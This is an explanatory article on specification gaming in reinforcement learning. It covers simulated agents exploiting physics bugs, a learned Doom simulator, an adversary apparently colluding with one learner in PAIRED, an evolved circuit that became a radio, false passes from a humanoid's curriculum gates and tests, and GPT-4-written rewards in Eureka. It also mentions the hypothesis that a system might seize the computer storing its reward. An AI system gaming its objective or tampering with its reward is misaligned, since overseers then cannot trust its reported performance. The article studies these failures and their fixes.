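Dharna and colleagues attribute the disappearing ramps to MuJoCo's contact physics but do not explain the error in detail. Such errors often arise because a simulator moves objects in small time steps and checks for collisions only at each step. If it checks every hundredth of a second, a ramp moving at 3 metres per second advances 3 centimetres between checks, so it can be more than halfway through a 5-centimetre wall before the simulator detects the collision. The simulator then pushes the two objects apart, and it may push the ramp out the far side if that is the shortest way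 out. Correcting a deep overlap can also require a very large force, which could throw a player into the air.

Neither trick would work with real ramps and walls. Shorter time steps and thicker walls make these simulation errors less likely, and a program can check whether an object has left the arena or gained energy without a source.

A third exploit obeyed the laws of physics, and a real robot with enough space could use it too. In an early version of the game, the arena had no boundary, so hiders could pick up an object, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run away. Dharna and colleagues say that the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub's summary of the team's account says that it happened only rarely.

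The researchers added walls and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside the play area. A single penalty would not have been enough, because a team that stays hidden for all 144 scoring steps earns 144 points. The penalty presumably applies at every step, in which case a hidden team outside the boundary loses 9 points a step, compared with 1 point for a visible team inside it.

### A simulator learned from recordings

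The hide-and-seek players exploited physics that people had programmed, whereas the simulator in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) was a neural network. The controller had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom, and its score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. The second network then served as the simulator, and a small controller practised entirely inside it. An evolutionary search adjusted the controller's 1,088 parameters to maximise a score, which is also the aim of reinforcement learning, though the method is different.

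In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to the simulator's unreliable predictions in situations that the random recordings had not covered. They also note that the controller received the simulator's internal memory as an input, so the search could find movements that manipulated this memory directly.

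To fix this, they made the simulator less predictable by raising a setting called the temperature, τ. In its standard form, it raises each outcome's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10 percent chance of firing, a temperature of 1.15 raises that chance to about 13 percent. A temperature of 0.5 lowers it to about 1 percent, and 0.1 lowers it to about 3 in 10 billion.

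The table gives the average number of steps survived by controllers trained at different temperatures. The scores in the real game are averages over 100 attempts.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost perfect in the simulator but did worse than random actions in the real game. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because the simulated monsters never fired at this temperature, whatever the controller did. The controller could score well without finding a loophole, and it had no fireballs to practice dodging. The gap at a temperature of 1.00 could reflect real exploitation, but the scores varied widely from game to game.

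At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived for 1,092 steps in the real game, well above the 750 required to solve the task. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing the controllers in the real game, where failures do no harm. Doing the same for a drone would mean flying several policies on hardware, including some that could crash.

For harder tasks, they recommend playing the real game with the trained controller, adding the new recordings to the data and retraining the simulator. The Stanford group had done much the same with its helicopter, refitting the physics model whenever a controller flew badly. This addresses the cause more directly, because the controller visits the situations where the simulator's predictions are wrong.

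According to Dharna and colleagues, learned simulators are becoming more common. A poor policy can exploit errors in these simulators and look excellent until someone tries it on a real machine, where the exploit cannot work.

### A humanoid that moved on its hips

Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated humanoid that learned an unexpected way to move, with no apparent error in the physics. The example comes from Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, whose 2023 paper, *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, used a GPU simulator called Brax. The reward favoured moving forward and staying stable while using little energy.

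The team wanted a collection of different gaits, not just the best one. Its algorithm sorted policies into a grid according to how much of the time each foot touched the ground:

foot contact = steps with the foot on the ground / total steps

The algorithm searched for the highest-scoring policy in each square of the grid. In one square, for example, the humanoid jumped forward quickly, with its left foot on the ground 30 percent of the time and its right foot 22 percent. The team expected the square for zero contact with both feet to stay empty, because they assumed the humanoid could not walk without touching the ground.

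In this kind of task, a termination condition usually ends the episode when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and helps the robot learn. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, then fall over and thrash about, and the penalties for wasted energy would obscure the value of its earlier steps.

When the team removed the rule as a test, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Both feet had almost no contact with the ground. An earlier evolutionary algorithm had found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped upside down and moved without using its feet.

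Removing a similar rule made no difference to the jet aerobatics policies, whose reward already specified the path the aircraft should follow. The humanoid's reward did not require it to walk on its feet, so the height rule had been enforcing that part of the task.

Whether the humanoid was gaming its specification depends on what the designer wanted. The result gave a team collecting unusual gaits an entry for a square that had seemed impossible to fill. A designer who wanted a walking robot would consider it a failure, and would fix it by restoring the height rule or penalising contact between the ground and anything except the feet.

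A real humanoid could probably slide on its hips too, though perhaps less easily. Real floors vary in friction, and sliding would wear down the robot's casing, a problem that doesn't arise in the simulator. The account does not include how fast the humanoid moved or whether anyone tried the gait on hardware.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which they attribute to a simulator bug. A movement that relies on such a bug can look similar to one a real robot could reproduce, so a designer would have to check the simulated contact forces to tell them apart.

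### An adversary that pushed one learner harder

In another case, the learners exploited an assumption about how they were being trained. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced PAIRED, a method for generating training tasks automatically. One network, the adversary, sets the tasks, and two others attempt them. The designer wants to train one of these, the protagonist, and uses the other, the antagonist, for comparison. The adversary's reward is called regret:

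regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The antagonist also trains to increase regret, while the protagonist trains to reduce it. An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failures could set impossible tasks, but PAIRED's adversary would gain nothing from these because both learners would fail. It gains most from tasks that the antagonist can do but the protagonist cannot yet.

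Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with an adversary that applied extra turning forces to the joints. The limit on these forces rose from 10 percent of the robot's own strength to 100 percent over the first 300 rounds of training. An adversary rewarded only for failure then made the task impossible, while PAIRED's adversary kept it solvable. The PAIRED policy also performed better with unfamiliar masses and amounts of friction.

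Dharna and colleagues describe another, unsuccessful robotics trial by the same team. The adversary could change the resistance of the robot's joints during an episode. It appeared to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and make the task easier for the antagonist. Suppose the antagonist scores 80 and the protagonist 70 under equal conditions, so that regret, the difference between their scores, is 10. If the adversary helps the antagonist and hinders the protagonist, the scores might become 90 and 20. Regret rises to 70, but it no longer measures what the protagonist has left to learn.

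The team did not establish how the adversary told the two learners apart. The learners may have moved differently, so that the robot's current position and speed revealed which one was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to positions the adversary could recognise. Dharna and colleagues call the behaviour collusion, but nobody has shown that the antagonist contributed to it.

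Dharna and colleagues do not report a fix. One option would be to set the whole sequence of forces before either learner moves and apply the same sequence to both, so that the adversary could not respond to what it observed during the episode.

Unequal forces are physically possible, so the same thing could happen if two real robots trained on a rig that pushed them. If the training takes place in a simulator, only the protagonist would be transferred to hardware, not the adversary, and it might perform poorly because its training tasks had been too hard to learn from.

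### Whether simulator bugs matter for real machines

Krakovna and colleagues argue that physically impossible exploits are relevant to real machines, even though real machines do not have simulator bugs. They attribute the underlying problem to a "failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer has made a false assumption about the world. A designer might falsely assume that a simulated wall is solid, just as the designer of a system that directs real traffic might falsely assume that the city's routing software has no security flaws.

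A 2002 experiment is a good test of this argument because it did not use a simulator. Bird and Layzell ran an evolutionary search on a physical circuit board, where a program could connect transistors and other parts by opening and closing switches. They wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which engineers would normally use to set the timing. Each circuit scored points for producing any signal, matching the target frequency and keeping a steady rhythm.

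Dharna and colleagues recount that the search found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The researchers had assumed that any signal would come from the circuit itself.

The case supports Krakovna and colleagues' main point, because a false assumption created a loophole in the real world without any simulator bug. The scoring formula also contributed to the problem. It rewarded circuits for amplifying noise and measured each signal for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A longer measurement would probably have exposed the fluctuations, and shielding the board would have blocked the radio signals. The circuit would presumably have failed in a room without computers, much as a simulator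 exploit fails outside the simulator.

The search could find this loophole because it tested its circuits on the real board. Most of the drone policies described earlier trained in simulation and stopped learning before they flew, so they cannot discover new loopholes on the real machine. A policy that relies on a simulator bug will fail there. The argument therefore applies most directly to machines that continue to learn on hardware, and to loopholes that exist in both the simulator and the real system.

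An example from the strategy game StarCraft II shows how such a shared loophole might arise. Researchers trained learners to command small armies, and the learners found that if they moved their units outside the area they controlled, the game's built-in program took over and fought well for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

Many real machines also have a backup controller that takes over in an emergency, and a simulator may include it. If a drone's policy keeps earning reward while the backup is flying, a policy that flies badly could score more by triggering the backup, and it could do the same on the real drone. One fix is to stop the reward when the backup takes over, although this could encourage the policy to trigger a takeover when its expected reward for flying on is negative.

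Krakovna and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a system acting in the real world might interfere with its own objective, for example by taking over the computer that stores its reward. The evolved circuit is not evidence for this, because it exploited the scoring formula without changing it.

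## A simulated humanoid whose curriculum and tests gave false passes

Parts of training other than the reward and the simulator can also mislead a designer. Designers rely on a curriculum gate to detect when a policy has learned a level, tests to measure how well it performs, and sometimes a reference motion to define the skill. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) treats these three as proxies, like the reward, and describes how all four went wrong in the training of one simulated humanoid.

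The humanoid is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69 kilograms. Its policy controls 11 joints in the legs and waist, while conventional controllers move the arms and neck. Bora trained the policy with PPO on a laptop for about 14 hours, which gave it the equivalent of five months of practice. Training began with standing and turning the torso while the arms moved. Later stages added walking at up to 2 metres per second, faster arm movements, and leg movements copied from a reference. The last stage needed 21 new inputs, whose weights started at zero so that the policy kept its existing skills.

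Bora worked alone, without an institution, and followed one policy from one random starting point, entirely in simulation. The incidents show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. But several of the arguments are short proofs that don't depend on the training run, and other teams have reported similar failures, including on a real humanoid.

### A reward that barely notices slow drift

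The reward for a walking robot usually combines a term for following a commanded velocity with many smaller terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* notes that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms. The table lists common terms, mostly as *Bridging the Gap* (2026) and *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) define them.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
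| Velocity tracking | matching the commanded speed and turn rate |
| Staying alive | every step without a fall |
| Action rate | the squared change in command since the last step |
| Joint acceleration | the squared acceleration of the joints |
| Joint limits | moving a joint past a soft limit |
| Foot air time | time each foot spends off the ground, to discourage shuffling |
| Foot slide | horizontal speed of a foot while it touches the ground |
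| Undesired contact | touching the ground with other parts of the body |
| Flat orientation | tilting the body |

A reward does not always need a long list of terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes a much shorter reward, and policies trained with it also worked on real robots.

The velocity term is often a Gaussian:

reward = exp(−(v − c)²/σ²)

Here v is the actual speed, c is the commanded speed and σ sets the tolerance. When the robot should stand still, c is 0, but with σ at 0.5 metres per second, a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second still earns 0.85 out of 1.

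Near zero, the lost reward is roughly v²/σ², so halving the drift cuts the loss to a quarter. Any benefit that grows in proportion to v will therefore outweigh the loss if the drift is slow enough. Bora suggests that stepping slightly forward may be easier than balancing on the spot. Suppose this benefit is worth 1 point for every metre per second:

| Drift (m/s) | Gaussian alone | With the benefit | With the benefit and a cost of 1.5 × speed |
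|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 1.061 | 0.911 |
| 0.2 | 0.852 | 1.052 | 0.752 |
| 0.3 | 0.698 | 0.998 | 0.548 |

With the benefit, the best policy drifts at about 0.13 metres per second. Increasing the Gaussian's weight would slow the drift but never stop it, because the Gaussian is flat at zero speed whatever its weight. A penalty proportional to absolute speed has the same slope however slow the drift, so with a weight of 1.5, standing still scores higher than drifting slightly whenever the benefit is less than 1.5 points per metre per second.

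Bora added this penalty when the command was to stand still, and measured a drift of 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. The earlier policy had crept forward every time, but the paper does not give its speed, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Other recent humanoid rewards also treat standing as a special case. When the command is near zero, *SSR* (2026) penalises the absolute distance of the joints from their default pose, and *FORGE* (2026) rewards keeping both feet on the ground and penalises movement. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) penalises turning when the robot should face straight ahead, but this penalty is another Gaussian, so by Bora's argument it would reduce slow turning without eliminating it.

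The Gaussian is also nearly flat far from its target. At a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second, with σ still at 0.5, standing still earns about 0.0001 and walking at 0.3 metres per second earns about 0.003. This may partly explain why a robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) never crossed its obstacle when velocity tracking was the only incentive to move forward.

### A waist twisted to its limit

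For rough terrain, Bora removed a penalty on turning the waist, because the settings came from a robot that turns with its hips instead. The waist then turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there at every step. This policy had an average reward of 27.4 and a fall rate of 2.8 percent, compared with 25.7 and 5.3 percent for the corrected policy. The two reward functions had different terms, so their totals aren't strictly comparable, but a designer watching either statistic would have preferred the policy that kept the waist twisted.

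If the reward has no term for the waist angle, the other terms determine it indirectly. If twisting one way always earns slightly more reward, the total reward keeps rising until the joint reaches its limit. A squared penalty prevents this because its slope grows with the angle. For example, if twisting earns 0.1 points per radian and the penalty is half the squared angle, the waist settles at 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

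The final reward set a target angle for the waist, which was zero half the time and otherwise up to 40 degrees in either direction. When commanded to turn 34 degrees, the policy turned the waist between 28 and 36 degrees. *FALCON* (2025) had already used nearly the same reward for a humanoid's waist to make the robot twist on command.

### A leg lift that passed with both feet down

In a later exercise, the humanoid had to stand on one leg and lift the other, following a reference motion. The curriculum made the reference motion larger whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (14 degrees).

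Suppose one joint misses its target by e during a fraction ρ of the motion, and no other error exceeds ε. With J joints, the average satisfies

average error ≤ ρe/J + ε

The lifting hip missed by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians. If this lasted for 30 percent of the motion, it added only about 0.03 radians (0.3 × 1.03/10) to the average. The logged average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the policy passed easily. If the other errors averaged 0.03 radians, the policy would have failed the gate only if the hip had missed by more than 7 radians, which is over a full turn.

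A threshold of 0.05 radians would have stopped this policy, but it would also have stopped one that lifted the leg properly with every joint 4 degrees (0.07 radians) off, because one large error and many small ones can produce the same average.

Requiring the robot not to fall did not help either, because a robot can stay up by keeping both feet on the ground. In *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a policy trained with an example method from Isaac Lab, a widely used training framework, kept its balance but stood still when commanded to walk at 0.625 metres per second. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a policy for a four-legged robot that never fell because it kept its feet on the ground, but its speed was off by 0.80 metres per second.

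Bora recommends checking the largest error among the joints that the motion moves. Here, that error was four times the threshold. The gate should also require the lifted foot to reach a minimum height and to carry less than 1 newton for long enough. The paper does not compare training under the old and new gates, so the effect on learning is unknown.

The fault here was mainly in the measurement, since the policy passed the gate without any pressure to exploit it. The policy received no reward for passing, so this was not specification gaming in the usual sense, although Bora argues that a gate still selects for whatever passes it.

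### A gate that never refuses

The gate increased the movement seven times, 41 to 44 training rounds apart. The fastest rate allowed was about one increase every 42 rounds, so the gate had passed the policy at every opportunity.

A gate that passes every policy gives no information about competence. If half of all policies are competent, passing an ordinary gate should raise a policy's chance of being competent above half, but passing this one leaves it at half. In information theory, the gate's result has zero entropy, so its mutual information with competence is also zero.

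The 59-degree miss exposed the fault in the gate. The seven passes alone did not prove it, since the policy might have been ready each time. Refusals do not prove that a gate works either, because a gate that refused at random would be as uninformative as one that always passed. Bora advises recording refusals and treating a curriculum with none as unvalidated.

Some gates test the outcome directly. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026), a robot moves to higher steps after reaching its goal three times in a row and returns to lower ones after failing five times in a row. According to *LoComposition* (2026), Isaac Lab's terrain curriculum promotes a robot that travels more than half the length of its terrain and demotes one that covers less than half the commanded distance. A robot that stands still when commanded to walk would fail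 both tests.

A gate can also be too strict. Bora at one point required the lifted foot to spend 50 percent of the swing in the air, but at half size the reference motion kept it there for only about 30 percent. The fix is to play the reference without the policy at every level and set each threshold no higher than the reference's result. This works only if the robot can execute the reference, which the leg lift later showed is not guaranteed.

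The curriculum also failed between training stages because the saved policy did not include its curriculum level. The speed limit had reached 1.7 metres per second, but it restarted at 1.0 and did not rise again for 2,000 rounds. The average terrain level also fell from 5.6 to 3.5. Later scores therefore came from easier tasks, and the policy got no practice at the higher speeds. Bora recommends saving the level with the policy and comparing stages on one fixed test.

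*CAP* (2026) uses such a test for its humanoid. It turns off the curriculum, draws obstacles from the hardest fifth of the range, and counts only the first outcome for each simulated robot. The choice of test can change which method looks best. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compared 14 curricula on five four-legged robots. On three of the robots, the method that did best on levels like those in training did not do best on unfamiliar terrain.

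### Pushes that arrived at the same point in the stride

To test the humanoid's balance, Bora reset a batch of simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them all. A push that changed the robots' speed by 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 percent of them, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50 percent.

The robots had started together and walked with the same gait, so each push hit all of them at about the same point in the stride. Suppose a small push causes a fall 80 percent of the time during the most vulnerable fifth of the stride, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. The average is 20 percent, but a synchronised test will give about 80 or 5 percent. Adding robots makes the result more precise but no closer to the average.

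This explains why the fall rates were unreliable, but it does not fully explain why the robot did worse under the weaker push. The two pushes may have arrived at slightly different points in the stride, or a hard push at that point may have forced a step that happened to keep the robot from falling. Bora does not distinguish between these possibilities.

The repair was to push each robot at a random time within a one-second window, longer than one step cycle. The fall rates then rose with the strength of the push:

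| Share of robots that fell | 0.5 m/s push | 1.0 m/s push | 1.5 m/s push | 2.0 m/s push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

These figures combine pushes from four directions, apparently with 32 robots per direction. Small differences could be due to chance, but the overall increase is too large for that. An apparent difference between left and right also disappeared.

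A one-second window does not weight all parts of the stride exactly equally. If a cycle lasts 0.8 seconds, the window covers a quarter of it twice. In the invented example, the measured fall rate could then be anywhere from 17 to 29 percent instead of 20. A window spanning a whole number of cycles would remove this error.

*Learning a Control Policy for Fall Prevention on an Assistive Walking Device* (2019) supports the importance of timing. Its policy could recover from the widest range of pushes 30 percent of the way through a leg's swing, and from the narrowest range at 90 percent. Synchronised starts can also distort training because a short batch of experience may come entirely from one part of the task, as *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The designer should therefore start the simulated robots at different points.

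Bora's test program also combined the results for different push directions incorrectly. It reported the strongest push that caused no falls from at least one direction, but the result was meant to show that the robot could survive that push from every direction. The result looked clean even though the robot fell 38 percent of the time when pushed from another direction. The program should have reported the result for the worst direction.

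### Foot lifts created by random commands

During training for the leg lift, the foot appeared to reach 61 to 69 percent of its target height. When Bora turned off the random variation in the policy's commands, the policy did not lift the foot at all.

The random commands varied the ankle targets by about 40 degrees, compared with 6 degrees for the hips. The ankle variation tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass and therefore its measured height. But the foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, more than half the robot's weight. Collecting more training data would only have measured the effect of the random commands more precisely.

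The fix is to test the policy without random commands and count the foot's height only when the foot carries less than 1 newton of load, so that the tipped foot scores zero.

Training reward can be just as misleading for choosing which version of a policy to use. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to balance on one leg and found almost no correlation between training reward and success in a separate simulator. The version they chose was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. It succeeded in 98.9 percent of trials with perfect sensor readings but only 61.8 percent with simulated sensor noise. When testing a policy, a designer therefore needs to remove the random commands used for learning but keep realistic sensor noise.

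### A pose that no reward could make possible

The leg lift failed partly because the reference pose was impossible to hold. All its joint angles were within their limits, but the robot's centre of mass lay 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. The ground can push up on the robot only within the outline of that foot, so a robot holding still in this pose would tip over.

Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and random commands. Each change affected the quantity it targeted, but none made the robot stand on one leg. A large penalty for falling pushes the policy towards the motion closest to the reference that the robot can perform without falling, and here that motion kept both feet on the ground. Changing the reward cannot make an impossible reference motion possible, though it can alter which possible motion counts as closest.

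The static check applies only to slow movements and held poses. A walking person's centre of mass passes beside the supporting foot, not over it, and does so safely because the body is moving. Zhou and colleagues use a more general measure called the capture point:

capture point = centre of mass + velocity/√(g/h)

where g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. The body can come to rest over the foot only if this point lies within the foot's outline. If Bora's robot had its centre of mass 1 metre above the ground, it would have needed to move towards the foot at about 0.66 metres per second to bring the capture point to its centre. In a held pose, it was not moving at all.

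To repair the reference, Bora leaned the supporting leg sideways. Each degree moved the centre of mass about 0.95 centimetres, so a lean of 20 degrees reduced the offset from 21 centimetres to 2. Although the motion was now possible, a policy that had to discover the lean from its reward failed to learn it, moving the joint by only 1 to 3 degrees.

Bora therefore added the reference directly to the motor commands, so that the policy only had to learn corrections. With no corrections, the repaired reference kept the foot off the ground for the whole motion. The paper does not report how well the finished policy performs the lift or whether it can withstand a push during it.

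### The same failure on a real humanoid

*HuB* (2025) describes balance policies for the Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot, and compares them with OmniH2O, an earlier method for training robots to copy human motion. When commanded to stand on one leg, the OmniH2O policy kept both feet on the ground and failed all five attempts, while the HuB policy succeeded in all five. Yet their average position errors were similar, at 32.1 millimetres for OmniH2O and 29.6 for HuB. These hardware results are good evidence that an average error can hide a missing skill.

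The same thing happened in simulation when the team removed a penalty for touching the ground with the wrong foot. The success rate for a high kick fell from 100 to 62 percent, while the average position error rose only from 67.2 to 67.7 millimetres. Most of the extra contacts were brief, but the test counts any wrong contact as a failure.

HuB also rejects reference motions whose centre of mass is more than 20 centimetres from the centre of the supporting foot, so it would apparently have narrowly rejected Bora's leg lift. But a G1's foot extends less than 3 centimetres to either side, so many of the remaining references must still be impossible to hold exactly. HuB uses a tolerant tracking reward, which lets the policy adjust the pose, and adds rewards for keeping the centre of mass over the foot and the correct foot in the air. These rewards can lead the policy from an impossible pose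 to a nearby one that preserves the skill.

Too much tolerance causes the opposite problem. When the team doubled it, the success rate for another one-legged pose fell from 100 to 73 percent. *Shooting for Contact* (2026) describes the same dilemma and recommends making the reference motion physically possible before training. *Kinodynamic Motion Retargeting for Humanoid Locomotion via Multi-Contact Whole-Body Trajectory Optimization* (2026) does this using measured forces between a person's feet and the ground. A real humanoid then tracks the corrected motion.

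False passes may also affect published comparisons. Zhou and colleagues tested eight general humanoid policies on 90 one-legged motions, and none achieved a single clean stance. Most of the policies often stayed upright by hopping or putting the other foot down. One of them, HoloMotion, avoided falling in about three quarters of the trials. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) defines success as keeping the height of the robot's root, the reference point of its body, within 25 centimetres of the target. A robot could pass that test while hopping. The eight policies had not been trained specifically for balance, so their failure is better evidence about the tests than about what such policies could learn.

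Average errors still have some value. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures with the choices of six robotics researchers who watched pairs of simulated motions. Average joint error matched the researchers' choices about 80 percent of the time, and a measure of correct foot contact matched them about 79 percent of the time. Foot contact alone is therefore no better than average joint error as a guide to overall quality, although it can show whether a robot is standing on one leg.

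The next test for Bora's humanoid would be a real robot, where the repaired leg lift might still fail because the simulated motors do not match the ones intended for the hardware. *ECO* (2026), which transferred walking policies to a real humanoid, found that with stiff ankle control, sensor noise made the robot unstable when its foot touched the ground. The team made the ankles more compliant and added realistic noise to the simulation.

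## Reward functions written by language models

Designers usually revise a reward by trial and error, as Bora did. A language model, a program trained on text that can also write code, can do much of this work. The model writes a reward function, a simulator trains a policy with it, and the model uses the training statistics to revise the function. A separate measure of success determines which version to keep, so an error in that measure can misdirect the whole search.

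### Eureka's search loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built this loop around GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They cite a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent considered the results suboptimal. Their search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. It does not see any existing reward.
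2. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which reports its terms separately.
3. PPO trains a policy with each reward, and a success measure supplied with the task scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score and the values of its terms at regular points during training.
5. It writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

The team ran the whole search five times per task, for a total of up to 400 reward functions. Some generated code did not run, but every first batch of 16 contained at least one working reward. Even if 70 percent of candidates had fatal bugs, all 16 would fail only about once in 300 batches.

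GPT-4 has fixed instructions for using the statistics, which are to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero and to rescale, rewrite or drop any term whose value hardly changes. In one run with a simulated humanoid, the reward for forward speed rose from about 1 to over 200, while the reward for upright posture stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for large commands, and the success score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When the team withheld the values of the separate terms and sent only the success score, average performance on nine tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

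GPT-4's revisions did not always do what it said they would. For a simulated hand turning an object, it added a "penalty" for fast rotation:

penalty = e^(−10(s − 5)) if s is above 5, otherwise 0

Here s is the object's rotation speed, presumably in radians per second. The penalty is almost 1 just above the threshold but less than 0.01 at a speed of 5.5, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object faster. The success score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though each score came from a single training run, so the rise could be luck. The search can tolerate mistakes like this because it keeps whichever reward scores best, regardless of why GPT-4 wrote it, but nothing in the loop corrects a mistake in the success measure.

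### The comparison with human-written rewards

The team tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine were tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a quadrotor hovering and making a humanoid run, and the other 20 required two robot hands. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the original rewards.

Ma and colleagues say that Eureka outperformed these rewards on 83 percent of tasks. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the rewards on all nine tasks in the first group and 15 of the 20 hand tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83 percent, so the headline figure apparently counts ties as wins. The average improvement was 52 percent, after the team limited the influence of a few very high scores.

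Engineers had tuned the training settings to suit the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka chose its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same measure that later decided the comparison. The result is therefore good evidence that the search can raise a given score, but weaker evidence that it produces better behaviour. For the quadrotor, the measure was only the distance from the target, so it would not detect the kind of oscillation that overheated Neuroflight's motors.

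Eureka also taught a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen, using a two-stage curriculum. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, with a reward written by GPT-4. It then trained with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that made up a spin. The finished policy completed many spins in a row, while policies trained on only one of the stages could not complete any. People, rather than GPT-4, devised the stages and the switch between them.

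### Safety instructions for a real robot

When a policy can raise its simulated score by straining its motors, the search favours rewards without safety terms. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by adding safety instructions to the task description. Their main test required a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to run at 2 metres per second. The instructions asked for a level torso at a height of 34 centimetres, smooth leg movements, small changes in command, and joints that stayed within their limits.

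GPT-4's final reward multiplied five scores, one for speed and four for the qualities in the instructions. The score for smoothness was:

`smoothness_reward = torch.exp(-0.1 * action_difference)`

`action_difference` is the overall size of the change in the joint commands since the previous step. `torch.exp` raises e to the power in brackets, so the score is 1 when the commands stay the same, 0.90 when they change by 1 and 0.61 when they change by 5. The reward is the product of its scores, so a joint outside its limits reduces the whole reward for that step to zero. GPT-4 chose the formulas and weights, but a person had already listed almost everything the reward should measure.

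Without the safety instructions, GPT-4 produced a simpler reward:

reward = e^(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 × (command change) − 0.25 × (rotation speed)

where v is the forward speed. The team compared the two rewards without domain randomisation:

| Safety instructions | Speed in the simulator | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Included | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Left out | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

The policy trained without the instructions was faster in the simulator but could not walk on the real robot. Its simpler reward had no terms for torso height, tilt or joint limits, and their absence is a more likely cause of the failure than the reward's treatment of abrupt commands. The simpler reward did penalize abrupt commands, and if both formulas measure the change in the same way, it penalized a change of 1 more than the safer reward did.

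The safety instructions did not change how the search chose between rewards. The success measure for running depended only on speed:

success per step = e^(−(v − 2)²/0.25)

At the average simulated speeds in the table, this gives about 0.70 for the safer policy and 0.89 for the one that failed on the robot. If the same search had included both rewards, it would probably have kept the one that produced the failed policy. The instructions helped by changing what GPT-4 proposed.

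### Letting GPT-4 choose the randomisation ranges

Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 propose the ranges for domain randomisation. They first ran the policy trained with the safer reward in the simulator, varying one physical parameter at a time. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeded became the bounds for that parameter. GPT-4 then chose which parameters to randomise and a range for each within its bounds. The table gives some ranges from one of its proposals.

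| Parameter | Values tested | Bounds given to GPT-4 | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

GPT-4 made 16 such proposals. The team trained policies for each and tested them all on the real robot, because scores from differently randomised simulators are not comparable. The robot ran along a 5-metre track:

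| Reward | Randomisation ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-written | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 | Human-written | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4 | The full bounds | 1.43 | 4.33 |
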